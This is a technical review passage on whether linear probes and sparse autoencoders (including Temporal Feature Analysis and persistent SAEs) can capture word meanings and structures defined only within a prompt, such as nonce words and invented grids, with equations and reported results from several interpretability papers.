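*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) distinguishes factual correctness, which depends on knowledge stored in the model's weights, from faithfulness to the context, which can mean repeating a false statement from the prompt. A statement about a made-up word, such as "A dax is a tool", can be true only in the second sense. A probe fitted on facts about sound and planets may work for such statements, but its accuracy on those facts isn't enough to show that it does.

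If researchers refit a probe for each context, a change in the score could come from the new probe instead of the model. For one prompt in Jayabahu's game, a new probe and an old one carried over from another prompt both classified every ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the old one 0.986. Jayabahu therefore recommends reporting results from both. For a made-up word, the old probe would show whether the model places the new meaning where it places familiar ones, and the new probe would show whether the vector contains the information at all. A sparse autoencoder whose directions are fixed in advance can't be refitted this way, and Lampinen and colleagues warn against assuming that such directions keep the same meaning throughout a context.

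## What a fixed feature dictionary can and cannot express

A linear probe looks for one property that a researcher has chosen. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns thousands of directions from ordinary text without labels, and describes each vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction stands for a concept the model uses. If so, an SAE trained once could show what the vectors in any prompt contain, including a prompt that defines a new word, as long as a list of old concepts can describe a new one.

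### From a vector to a short list of features

Researchers usually train an SAE on vectors from one layer of a finished model. It processes the vector x at each token in three steps:

1. The *encoder* computes a score for every feature, z = ReLU(Wx + c), where W and c are learned numbers and ReLU turns negative scores into zero.
2. The list of scores z is the *sparse code*, in which nearly all entries are zero. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, for example, trained SAEs with 16,384 features, of which about 40 are active at a time.
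3. The *decoder* multiplies each feature's direction d_k by its score and adds up the results. The reconstruction is x̂ = b + Σ z_k d_k, where b is a fixed offset.

The directions d_k make up the *feature dictionary*. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, writes the training objective as the average, over many vectors, of

‖x − x̂‖² + 2λ Σ z_k.

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity, so a larger λ leads to fewer active features. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by doubling all the directions and halving all the scores. A *TopK* SAE has no penalty and keeps the K highest scores for each token, while *BatchTopK* keeps K per token on average.

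The penalty removes weak components first. If the directions are at right angles and a vector has a component of size a along one of them, the best score for that feature is a − λ, or zero if a is smaller than λ.

After training, researchers name a feature by reading the passages where its score is highest and checking which output words it promotes.

An SAE's encoder and directions don't change after training, but its code changes with every token, so the second "dax" in a prompt can have a different code from the first. A fixed dictionary can describe a huge number of combinations, since there are more than 10^120 ways to choose 40 features out of 16,384, even ignoring differences in strength. However, it can't add a direction when a prompt introduces something new.

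### Rebuilding, naming and relating

Saying that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) captures a new meaning could mean that it reconstructs the word's vector, identifies the concept in that vector, or shows how the concept relates to others. An SAE may do one of these without doing the others.

A dictionary can rebuild vectors even if its directions don't represent concepts. For example, the 4,096 axes of Llama-3.1-8B's vector space and their opposites would make a dictionary of 8,192 directions that could rebuild any vector perfectly, though the codes would not be sparse. Sparse codes leave out some of the vector. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained three standard kinds of SAE on Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs explained 60% to 79% of the variance in its vectors, depending on the SAE and the type of text, and a new meaning could be in the unexplained part. Dorrell also shows that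 once no vector's error is longer than λ, adding a feature can't improve an otherwise optimised dictionary. If a prompt shifts a word's vector by less than λ, the code may not reflect the shift.

Naming also requires that a feature's name still fit the new prompt. Dorrell derived conditions that the features of an optimal dictionary must meet. For example, no feature can be active only when another one is. An SAE for GPT-2 small met this condition for all 14 million feature pairs tested on the web text it was trained on, and also on English Wikipedia. On French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, some pairs failed. A feature that responded to islands and beaches in the training text responded to nested indentation in code. A random walk over an invented grid is also very different from web text, so a feature's usual name may be wrong there too, although Dorrell didn't test such prompts.

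Relations are harder to read from a code because it lists features and their strengths but not how the features are connected. To find out whether a dax is similar to a hammer, a researcher has to compare the codes of both words.

### A dax without a dax feature

The following account of how an SAE would handle a newly defined word is inferred from the SAE's design, not from experiments.

Suppose a prompt defines a dax as a small blue tool, and the model copies this content into the vector at the second "dax". The code could then contain "small", "blue" and "tool", along with features for the word's spelling. Together they might rebuild most of the vector and give a researcher a good idea of the meaning, without a "dax" feature. If the vector contains only a pointer to the definition, the three features would be missing because the content is not in the vector, not because the SAE failed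 to capture it.

The description works best if the dictionary contains general features that can be recombined. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) illustrate this in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* with someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word is efficient until the person needs to describe a tree on its own and has to add a second word, "nosidewalk". The words "tree" and "sidewalk" take up no more of the vocabulary than these two and also cover new situations.

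The activity penalty can work against such general features. Suppose a model represents a labrador as the sum of a "dog" direction and a "labrador" direction, both of length 1 and at right angles. Using two features gives a total activity of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature that points along the sum has an activity of only √2 ≈ 1.41, so training favours it and the "dog" feature stays off for labradors, which is called *feature absorption*. Dorrell shows that the objective rules out a pair of distinct features in which one is active only when the other is, so absorption doesn't have to reflect anything about the model.

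Absorption could hide what a made-up word has in common with a real one. "Hammer" may have its own feature that has absorbed the general "tool" feature, so "tool" no longer activates on it, while "dax" has no feature of its own and activates "tool". The two codes would have no feature in common, even if the model represents both words as tools. With an unlimited number of features, one optimal dictionary has a separate direction for every training vector. It would fit its training text very well but contain no general concepts for describing a dax.

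#### Two new words at once

A prompt might define a dax as a small blue tool and a wug as a large red fruit, then ask which is bigger. At the end of the question, a single vector could contain information about both. The dictionary features active in that vector might be "dax", "wug", "small", "blue", "tool", "large", "red" and "fruit". The same features would be active if the definitions were swapped, so the list doesn't show whether the dax or the wug is blue.

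The sum of the features would also be the same, so a model that stored the facts only as this sum couldn't tell the two prompts apart either. It would need something else, such as separate vectors at separate tokens or the binding tags that Feng and Steinhardt found. Such tags might have features in the dictionary, since models seem to use them across many tasks. A researcher could then match the tag in the code at "dax" with the tag in the code at "blue", but would have to compare codes from different tokens and know which tags go together.

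### The grid as a combination of familiar words

If the neighbour-mixing explanation is right, the average vector for "milk" is a blend of the vectors for "milk" and its four neighbours on the grid. All five are common words, so a dictionary trained on ordinary text probably has features for them and could use those to rebuild the average vector, without a feature for "second row, second column". This inference depends on the neighbours' contributions keeping the neighbours' own directions. Attention heads may rotate what they copy, in which case the dictionary would need features for something like "preceded by bird".

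Even when a dictionary can rebuild these vectors, its codes may lose the map. On the ring apple–fig–pear–onion, one mixing step turns "apple" into apple + ½ fig + ½ onion. Suppose each word has one feature and all the directions are at right angles. The number of features that a TopK SAE keeps then makes a large difference:

| Features kept | Code for "apple" | Share of squared length rebuilt | Ring visible in the codes |
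|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | apple 1, fig ½, onion ½ | 100% | yes |
| 1 | apple 1 | 67% | no |

With one feature, the codes are the same as without any mixing. An SAE with an activity penalty has the same problem once λ reaches ½, because the neighbours' scores fall to zero. The neighbours' contributions are lost first because they are the weaker part of each vector, and the reconstruction score can still be fairly good without them.

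A few features might instead represent position directly. Scores can't be negative, so an SAE has to split a coordinate that takes both positive and negative values. Dorrell proves for one-dimensional data that a quantity active more than half the time gets two features with opposite directions. By the same logic, a flat map would need about four, for left, right, up and down. But jackransome found that the map's plane changes when the same words are rearranged, so no fixed set of four features would work for every invented map. A researcher would have to find the relevant features again for each prompt.

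### Independence across tokens

Lubana and colleagues have a more general objection, which is that the training objective ignores the order and connectedness of text. They interpret it in Bayesian terms as a search for the most probable codes. The error term measures how well the codes fit the vectors. The penalty corresponds to a *prior*, which is how probable a set of codes is before anyone looks at the vectors. Because the penalty is a sum over tokens, the prior is a product:

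P(z_1, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z_1)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T)),

where R(z_t) is the penalty for the code at token t. A product of identical factors means that the codes are independent and all follow the same distribution. In practical terms, shuffling all the vectors of a text would leave the objective unchanged. The objective doesn't reward a feature for staying active throughout a passage about the same thing, for instance.

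The prior therefore assigns the number of active features the same distribution at every position, whether early or late in a text. A TopK SAE is the most restrictive, since it always keeps exactly K features. BatchTopK can give one token more features if other tokens get fewer, and an SAE trained with a sparsity penalty lets the number vary freely.

#### Switching between features

Suppose the vectors around a point x fill a region with m dimensions, and the SAE can use K features at a time. As long as the same K features are active, the reconstructions can fill at most K dimensions. If K is smaller than m, these reconstructions can't cover the region accurately, so an SAE with low error must switch to different features somewhere near x.

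For example, suppose the vectors are scattered over a small, flat, two-dimensional patch (m = 2) and the SAE can use only one feature at a time (K = 1). One feature covers a line, so vectors to either side of the line need other features. Two vectors that almost coincide can then have codes with no feature in common, and a smooth arrangement such as a map breaks into pieces. Lubana and colleagues state the result for K ≤ m, but their proof covers only K < m. K < m is the correct condition, because when K = m = 1, the points can lie on a straight line and a single feature along that line can represent all of them.

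#### Measurements on real text

Lubana and colleagues tested these assumptions on vectors from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B as the models read ordinary text. They first measured how many dimensions the vectors occupy at each position:

dimension at position t = 1 / (average squared cosine between the vectors at t in two different texts).

If the vectors are spread evenly over k directions at right angles, two of them match with probability 1/k and the measured dimension is k. This dimension grew steadily with position but stayed nearly constant when the researchers shuffled the positions within each text. They conclude that later vectors contain more concepts and therefore need more active features.

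The measured dimension could grow because texts become more different from one another as they go on, even if no single vector contains more features. For example, if every vector contained just one feature, chosen at random from 1,000, the measured dimension would be 1,000. The measurement also covers vectors from many texts, whereas the switching argument depends on the region around a single vector. And to justify the formula, Lubana and colleagues assume a fixed dictionary in which only the strengths of the features change. So the result may be evidence against constant sparsity, but not against fixed directions.

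Their other measurement is stronger evidence against independence. They best approximated the vector at one position with a weighted sum of earlier vectors in the same text. With 500 tokens of context, these sums explained up to 80% of the variance, whereas 500 random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional space would explain about 12% of a random vector. Part of the difference may come from directions common to all text, but the vectors are clearly not independent. The similarity between a vector and those 5 to 20 tokens before it also changed with position, so its statistical relationship to the recent context isn't constant.

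Lubana and colleagues therefore propose an alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, which predicts part of each vector from the earlier ones.

### A poor prior can still give a good code

An SAE's codes may still be good when its prior doesn't match the data. The SAE applies the same encoder to every token, so related vectors can get related codes even though the objective includes no comparison between them. The prior matters more when the SAE has to leave something out, as when it can keep only one feature on the ring of four.

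Features within a vector don't have to be independent either. Dorrell finds that a dictionary can keep two strongly correlated features apart if the data include cases where one is off and the other takes its extreme values. A few such examples can be enough to separate them.

Peng and colleagues give the fullest defence of SAEs. They assume that every vector is a sum of a small, bounded number of *atomic features*. They prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE with a suitable limit on active features recovers the most common atomic features, and recovers more as its dictionary grows. It follows that SAEs of different sizes, or trained on different text, should share many features.

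They tested the prediction on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 features had a match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components. This is good evidence that SAEs find something stable, though many features had no match.

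#### The number of active features

Peng and colleagues also found that a feature for the initial letter "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. When they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest ones, the drop in accuracy disappeared. They suggest that the loss of general features may come mostly from too tight a limit on the number of active features.

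This seems to conflict with Dorrell's proof that an optimal dictionary can't keep both "dog" and "labrador". The results probably differ because they use different objectives. Dorrell's objective penalizes total activity, so using two features adds a larger penalty than using one. Peng and colleagues limit only the number of active features, so using both adds no penalty as long as the code stays within the limit. If this explains the difference, whether "dax" and "hammer" share a "tool" feature could depend on the type of SAE and not just on the model.

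The switching argument is also compatible with the theory of atomic features. The proof by Peng and colleagues relies on the best set of features changing little between nearby vectors, which seems to contradict what Lubana and colleagues prove. But if each vector is a sum of at most K atoms, the vectors that use the same atoms span at most K dimensions, so an SAE has to switch features between them only if it is limited to fewer than K active features.

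This is fairly encouraging for a dax, because "small", "blue" and "tool" are common concepts that an SAE should recover early. But the theory guarantees recovery only for concepts that are common in the training text, which excludes a position on a newly invented map. The embedding models also give no direct evidence about words inside a prompt, since they produce one vector for a whole text.

#### Groups of features

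Reading several features together may reveal what no single feature shows. Costa and Tolooshams measured how much active features overlap. The squared length of their sum (leaving out the offset b) is

Σ z_i² + 2 Σ (d_i · d_j) z_i z_j,

where the second sum runs over all pairs. Two features of strength 1 at an angle of 60 degrees give 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so a third of the total comes from their overlap. In SAEs whose encoder and decoder have separate weights, the pairwise terms, counted without their signs, amounted to roughly 40% to 50% of the total. A list of separate features therefore leaves out a good deal of how the reconstruction is put together. Costa and Tolooshams stress that this measures how the SAE distributes the length of the vector, not whether a group of features has a meaning or affects the model.

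A group of features that fits a known map is also weak evidence by itself. With sixteen words and thousands of features, some weighted combination of features will reproduce any arrangement of the words, as long as no word's code is a weighted sum of the other fifteen. A researcher would need to choose the group using some walks and check that it recovers the map from other walks.

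## Feature dictionaries tested on meaning built in context

Lubana and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether a feature dictionary can describe a structure that exists only in the prompt. They gave several SAEs the vectors from a graph-tracing prompt and looked for the graph in the codes. Their own alternative, *Temporal Feature Analysis*, recovered the graph much more clearly. However, it blends information from earlier words, which can produce a map by itself.

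### Splitting each vector in two

In a story about a day at the beach, the vector at each new word contains information about the beach, which earlier vectors also contained, and information about the word itself, which is new. Temporal Feature Analysis separates the two. It writes the vector at token t as

x_t ≈ D z_p,t + D z_n,t,

where the columns of D are the feature directions, z_p,t is the *predicted code* and z_n,t is the *novel code*. Both codes use the same dictionary. The method computes them in three steps:

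1. An encoder turns the current vector and all earlier ones into feature scores.
2. An attention layer compares the current scores with the earlier ones and blends the earlier ones into the predicted code. This layer belongs to the analyser, not to the language model.
3. The analyser subtracts D z_p,t from x_t and encodes the remainder as an ordinary SAE would: z_n,t = σ(Dᵀ(x_t − D z_p,t)), where σ keeps only the largest scores.

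Training minimises the average of

‖x_t − D(z_p,t + z_n,t)‖² + λR(z_n,t),

where R is the sparsity penalty. The penalty covers only the novel code, so the predicted code can use any number of features. The assumption that codes are independent across tokens now also applies only to the novel code. "Predicted" is a slightly misleading name, because the current vector helps to determine which earlier tokens the attention layer draws on.

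Lubana and colleagues trained the analyser on one billion token vectors, recorded from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B as it processed text from the Pile, a large public collection. They also trained three kinds of SAE from scratch on the same data, because results from ready-made SAEs varied widely with their source.

### Results on ordinary text

The two approaches rebuild vectors about equally well. On stories, the normalised error was 0.139 for Temporal Feature Analysis and 0.152 for the best SAE. The errors were equal on web text, and the SAE's error was slightly lower on code, at 0.149 against 0.152.

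The codes differ more in what they represent. Lubana and colleagues split each text's sequence of vectors into a slow part and a fast part, much as an audio filter separates bass from treble. They then measured how far each code agreed with each part about which tokens are similar, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement:

| Code | Slow part | Fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted code | 0.75 | 0.18 |
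| Novel code | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

The SAEs therefore mostly reflect what changes from word to word. The predicted code's high score for the slow part is partly to be expected, because a blend of many earlier codes usually changes slowly whatever it represents.

The predicted part makes up roughly three-quarters or more of the reconstruction's length, but alone it explains only 11% to 17% of the variance in the vectors. The novel part explains about 65%, so most of what distinguishes one vector from another is still in the sparse code.

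#### Sentences that mislead the reader

Lubana and colleagues also used *garden-path sentences*, such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be a verb. They compared 50 of these with 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". Grouping the words by their predicted codes gave the correct reading, while grouping them by their SAE codes gave the misleading one. The similarity between the predicted codes for subject, verb and object was nearly the same in both versions, but the similarity between the SAE codes varied a great deal.

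This is weaker evidence of grammar than it seems, because a slowly changing code would give similar values in almost any sentence. Later words can't change earlier vectors, so only the vectors from "the boat" onwards can reflect the correct reading. A stricter test would compare those vectors.

### The test on an invented grid

For the graph-tracing test, Lubana and colleagues placed nine random words on a 3×3 grid and gave Gemma-2-2B a 500-word walk through it. PCA of the model's own vectors showed the grid. They then passed the vectors through the SAEs and the analyser and ran PCA on the resulting codes. The grid was clear in the analyser's predicted code, but only partly visible in its novel code and in the SAEs' codes. Results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B, although the SAEs for that model had not finished training.

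If neighbour mixing produces the grid, the SAEs should lose part of it, as they did, because sparse codes lose the neighbours' weaker contributions first. However, the comparison relies on plots, and a distance correlation for each code would show how much of the grid the SAEs lost.

Lubana and colleagues also tried to change the model's predictions by moving the last word of a walk to another word's position, much as Park and colleagues had done, but they did it by editing the codes. Editing the predicted code worked for four of the nine words. They state in the main text that no other code allowed such edits, but report in the appendix that two of those four words also responded to edits of the novel code.

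Four out of nine is a modest result. On a 3×3 grid, a randomly chosen word is a neighbour of the target about 30% of the time, so an edit could seem to succeed by luck under a loose definition of success. Still, the ordinary SAEs allowed essentially no successful edits.

#### A map made by the analyser

The predicted code has an advantage on this task that may have little to do with the language model. In a random walk, the words just before "milk" are its neighbours or lie two steps away, so an analyser that blends the codes of recent words will mix neighbours together even if the model hasn't.

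The map could appear in the predicted code even if none of Gemma's vectors contained it. Suppose that each vector represented only its own word, not the neighbouring words, and that the nine words' vectors had equal length and were at right angles to each other. Suppose also that the analyser's attention averaged the vectors of the two preceding words. Averaging the result over all occurrences of each word gives nine points. Their first two principal components form an evenly spaced 3×3 grid and account for 94% of the variance between the points.

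The real analyser's attention is more selective than this, and Gemma's vectors show the grid before any analysis, so the grid isn't purely an artefact. But the blending could explain why the grid looks so much clearer in the predicted code than in the SAE codes. A simple control would be to average an ordinary SAE's codes over the preceding few words and run PCA again. If the grid became equally clear, the advantage would come from the averaging.

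*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a method that avoids the problem. It computes each code from the current vector alone, as an ordinary SAE does, but reserves some features for high-level information. An extra training term encourages those features to stay similar at nearby tokens and to differ between texts. Any grid in the codes from such an SAE would have to come from the model's own vectors.

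### An outside comparison

The developers of Temporal Feature Analysis ran all of these tests, and an independent replication of the grid result is hard to find. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, did compare how well the method rebuilds vectors, and got a less favourable result. They used dictionaries of 16,384 features on Gemma-2-2B and measured the share of variance explained, first with only the 20 largest scores for each token and then with all of them:

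| Method | 20 largest scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE (BatchTopK) | 0.717 | 0.729 |
| Persistent SAE | 0.689 | 0.725 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 0.294 | 0.623 |

Temporal Feature Analysis used an average of about 3,700 features per token, although its attention layer adds roughly a billion parameters. Luo and colleagues were promoting a rival method. Lubana and colleagues report that during training, mainly in Llama models, the novel code sometimes suddenly became dominant and made the predicted code useless. The analyser's performance may therefore depend heavily on how researchers train it.

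#### Features that persist

The rival method gives each feature a memory. If a_j(t) is the score of feature j at token t, the decoder uses

h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t − 1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t),

where training sets λ_j separately for each feature. One feature in Gemma, for terms from cosmology, has a λ of 0.918, so a single activation fades to half its strength after about eight tokens. A feature for the word "In" at the start of a sentence has a λ of almost zero and fades at once. Most features turned out to be fast, and the slow ones tended to follow the topic of a passage.

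Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the states of slow features are smooth partly by construction. In Gemma, the slow features' raw scores fluctuated more than those of an ordinary SAE, and the states were smooth only because of the memory. On a random walk, this memory would also mix neighbours, so a map found in a Persistent SAE's states would need the same control as a map found in a predicted code.

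Their analysis of ordinary SAEs is more useful for studying new meanings. They tested whether a feature's score at one token helps to rebuild the next token's vector along the same direction. It helped slightly for about 80% of the features in Gemma, and the effect disappeared when they took the earlier scores from unrelated text. So some of the information shared between neighbouring tokens stays in directions that the dictionary already has. This doesn't establish that a fixed dictionary can describe neighbour mixing, because the next word in ordinary text is often about the same topic, and the same direction could be active again without the model having copied anything.

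### Fixed directions and a changing code

Temporal Feature Analysis still has a fixed dictionary, D, so a prompt that defines a new concept cannot add a direction for it. But unlike an ordinary SAE, which always gives the same vector the same code, it can give a vector different codes depending on the preceding text.

If the predicted code succeeds on the grid, the SAEs' existing directions are enough to represent the map without one for "second row, second column," at least when the code can use thousands of them. The SAEs' trouble with the grid is then more likely to come from the sparsity limit and the separate treatment of each token than from the fixed list of directions.

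A code with thousands of active features is hard to interpret, but Lubana and colleagues argue that the number of features overstates its complexity. The predicted codes they examined used about 2,000 features but effectively varied along only 20 to 30 directions. The novel codes used about 8,000 features and varied along roughly 400 directions. A researcher could in principle study the 20 to 30 directions instead of the individual features, but each direction would be a combination of features without a ready-made name. The named features that Lubana and colleagues give as examples, such as ones for optimism and slang, come from the novel code, where the grid was only partly visible.

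The earlier tokens may offer a shorter description. Ignoring some learned transformations, the predicted code is a weighted blend of their codes, so the weights act as a code over a temporary dictionary, the text so far. If the second "dax" in a prompt had large weights on "small", "blue" and "tool", that would suggest where its content came from, without requiring a "dax" feature. Nobody seems to have tried this on a made-up word. Researchers would need to check the weights against the model's own attention, since the analyser might draw on the definition for reasons unrelated to how the model uses it.

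### Familiar shapes in ordinary SAEs

Ordinary SAEs may preserve more geometry than their individual features suggest. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts that Llama-3.1-8B represents as smooth curves or surfaces, including years, colours, temperatures and the days of the week. Several of them also worked on Temporal Feature Analysis. They argue that an SAE with low reconstruction error must preserve such a shape somewhere in its codes, and that the question is whether the preserved shape is usable.

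An SAE could do this by *capture*, in which a small group of features is active for every point on the shape and their strengths give the position, like coordinates on a map. It could instead use *tiling*, in which each feature covers one patch of the shape. For the days of the week, capture might use a few features that are active for every day, while tiling might use a separate feature for each day.

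Bhalla and colleagues prove that a feature dictionary can capture the shape under fairly strict conditions. Their proof assumes that the shape lies in k dimensions, that some k features span exactly those dimensions, that the error is low, and that every pair of directions in the dictionary has a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). An ideal sparse encoder will then find those k features. For a flat ring, k is 2 and the limit is 1/3, so every pair of directions must be more than about 70 degrees apart. One pair of near-duplicate features would break this condition, and a trained encoder may fall short of an ideal one.

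Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on 500 million tokens, with 64 to 256 active features per token, and kept only those that explained over 85% of the variance. In practice, these SAEs used many more features to rebuild a shape than the shape has dimensions. Among the features for years, some responded to the last digit, so they became active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Bhalla and colleagues call this mixture of overlapping, partly redundant features *dilution*.

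#### Finding the features that belong together

The shape is still recoverable if a researcher knows which features to combine. Features that tile a shape may point in quite different directions, so Bhalla and colleagues looked at which ones tend to be active together. They recorded each feature as on (s_i = 1) or off (s_i = −1) and fitted the *Ising model*, which physicists developed for magnets:

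P(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i).

The first sum runs over all pairs of features. The term h_i accounts for how often a feature is active overall. J_ij accounts for the remaining tendency of two features to be active together, if it is positive, or to exclude each other, if it is negative. A strongly positive or strongly negative J_ij suggests that the two features describe the same shape. Without any labels, the method found groups for temperature, colour, political bias and, unexpectedly, measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

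This is evidence for SAEs, but it concerns concepts that are common in training text. The features for "milk", "bird" and "sand" would not be expected to form a group until a prompt puts those words next to each other, so the model would have to be fitted again on walks over each new map. Bhalla and colleagues also call the approach unreliable, because a single feature often takes part in several shapes, and consider it a workaround until better tools exist.

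### Features for tasks set by examples

SAEs have done better at describing the task in a prompt. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) studies *task vectors*, which represent a task the model has picked up from examples, such as giving the opposite of a word. Feeding these vectors from Gemma 1 2B directly into an SAE gave codes with more than ten active features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task. The researchers then optimised each code to use fewer features while preserving the vector's effect on the model's predictions, which removed 50% to 80% of the active features.

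Some of the remaining features represented carrying out a particular task. The antonym feature is also active in ordinary text, in phrases such as "hot and cold". The dictionary thus contained suitable directions, but the SAE's own encoder did not select them cleanly. The tasks were familiar, so it isn't surprising that a dictionary trained on ordinary text had features for them.

#### Made-up words

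Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, come closest to an SAE test on nonce words. In one of their tasks, a prompt states that "every storpist is a stopin", along with other rules of this kind, and then asks Gemma-2-2B to complete the rule for a storpist. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly, and looked for features that were active at the last token of the prompt in at least 90% of cases. They then removed those features and measured the accuracy again:

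| SAE | Features removed | Accuracy afterwards | After removing similar random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 78 | 71.3% | 94.4% |
| TopK | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Matryoshka | 20 | 17.9% | 92.1% |

A Matryoshka SAE learns small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, so the smallest has to contain general features. Twenty features out of about 65,000 were essential to most of the correct answers. Some of them also appeared in other tasks that required the model to look something up in the prompt, but none were among the features Hoang and colleagues had selected for facts about cities and countries.

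These features can't represent what a storpist is, because a feature passes the 90% threshold only if it is active across prompts with different words and rules. It can therefore represent looking up a rule, but not the content of any particular one. Hoang and colleagues call such features pointer-like. Consistent with this, removing one of them usually affected different output words in different prompts. The task also doesn't require much understanding, because an induction circuit could find the earlier "storpist is a" and copy the word after it.

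The features come from the last token of the prompt, not from the made-up word. There seem to be no published tests that apply an SAE to the vector at a newly defined word. Gemma-2-2B would be convenient for such a test because SAEs for it are already available. A researcher could compare the SAE codes for "storpist" when it is defined as a tool and when it is defined as a fruit.
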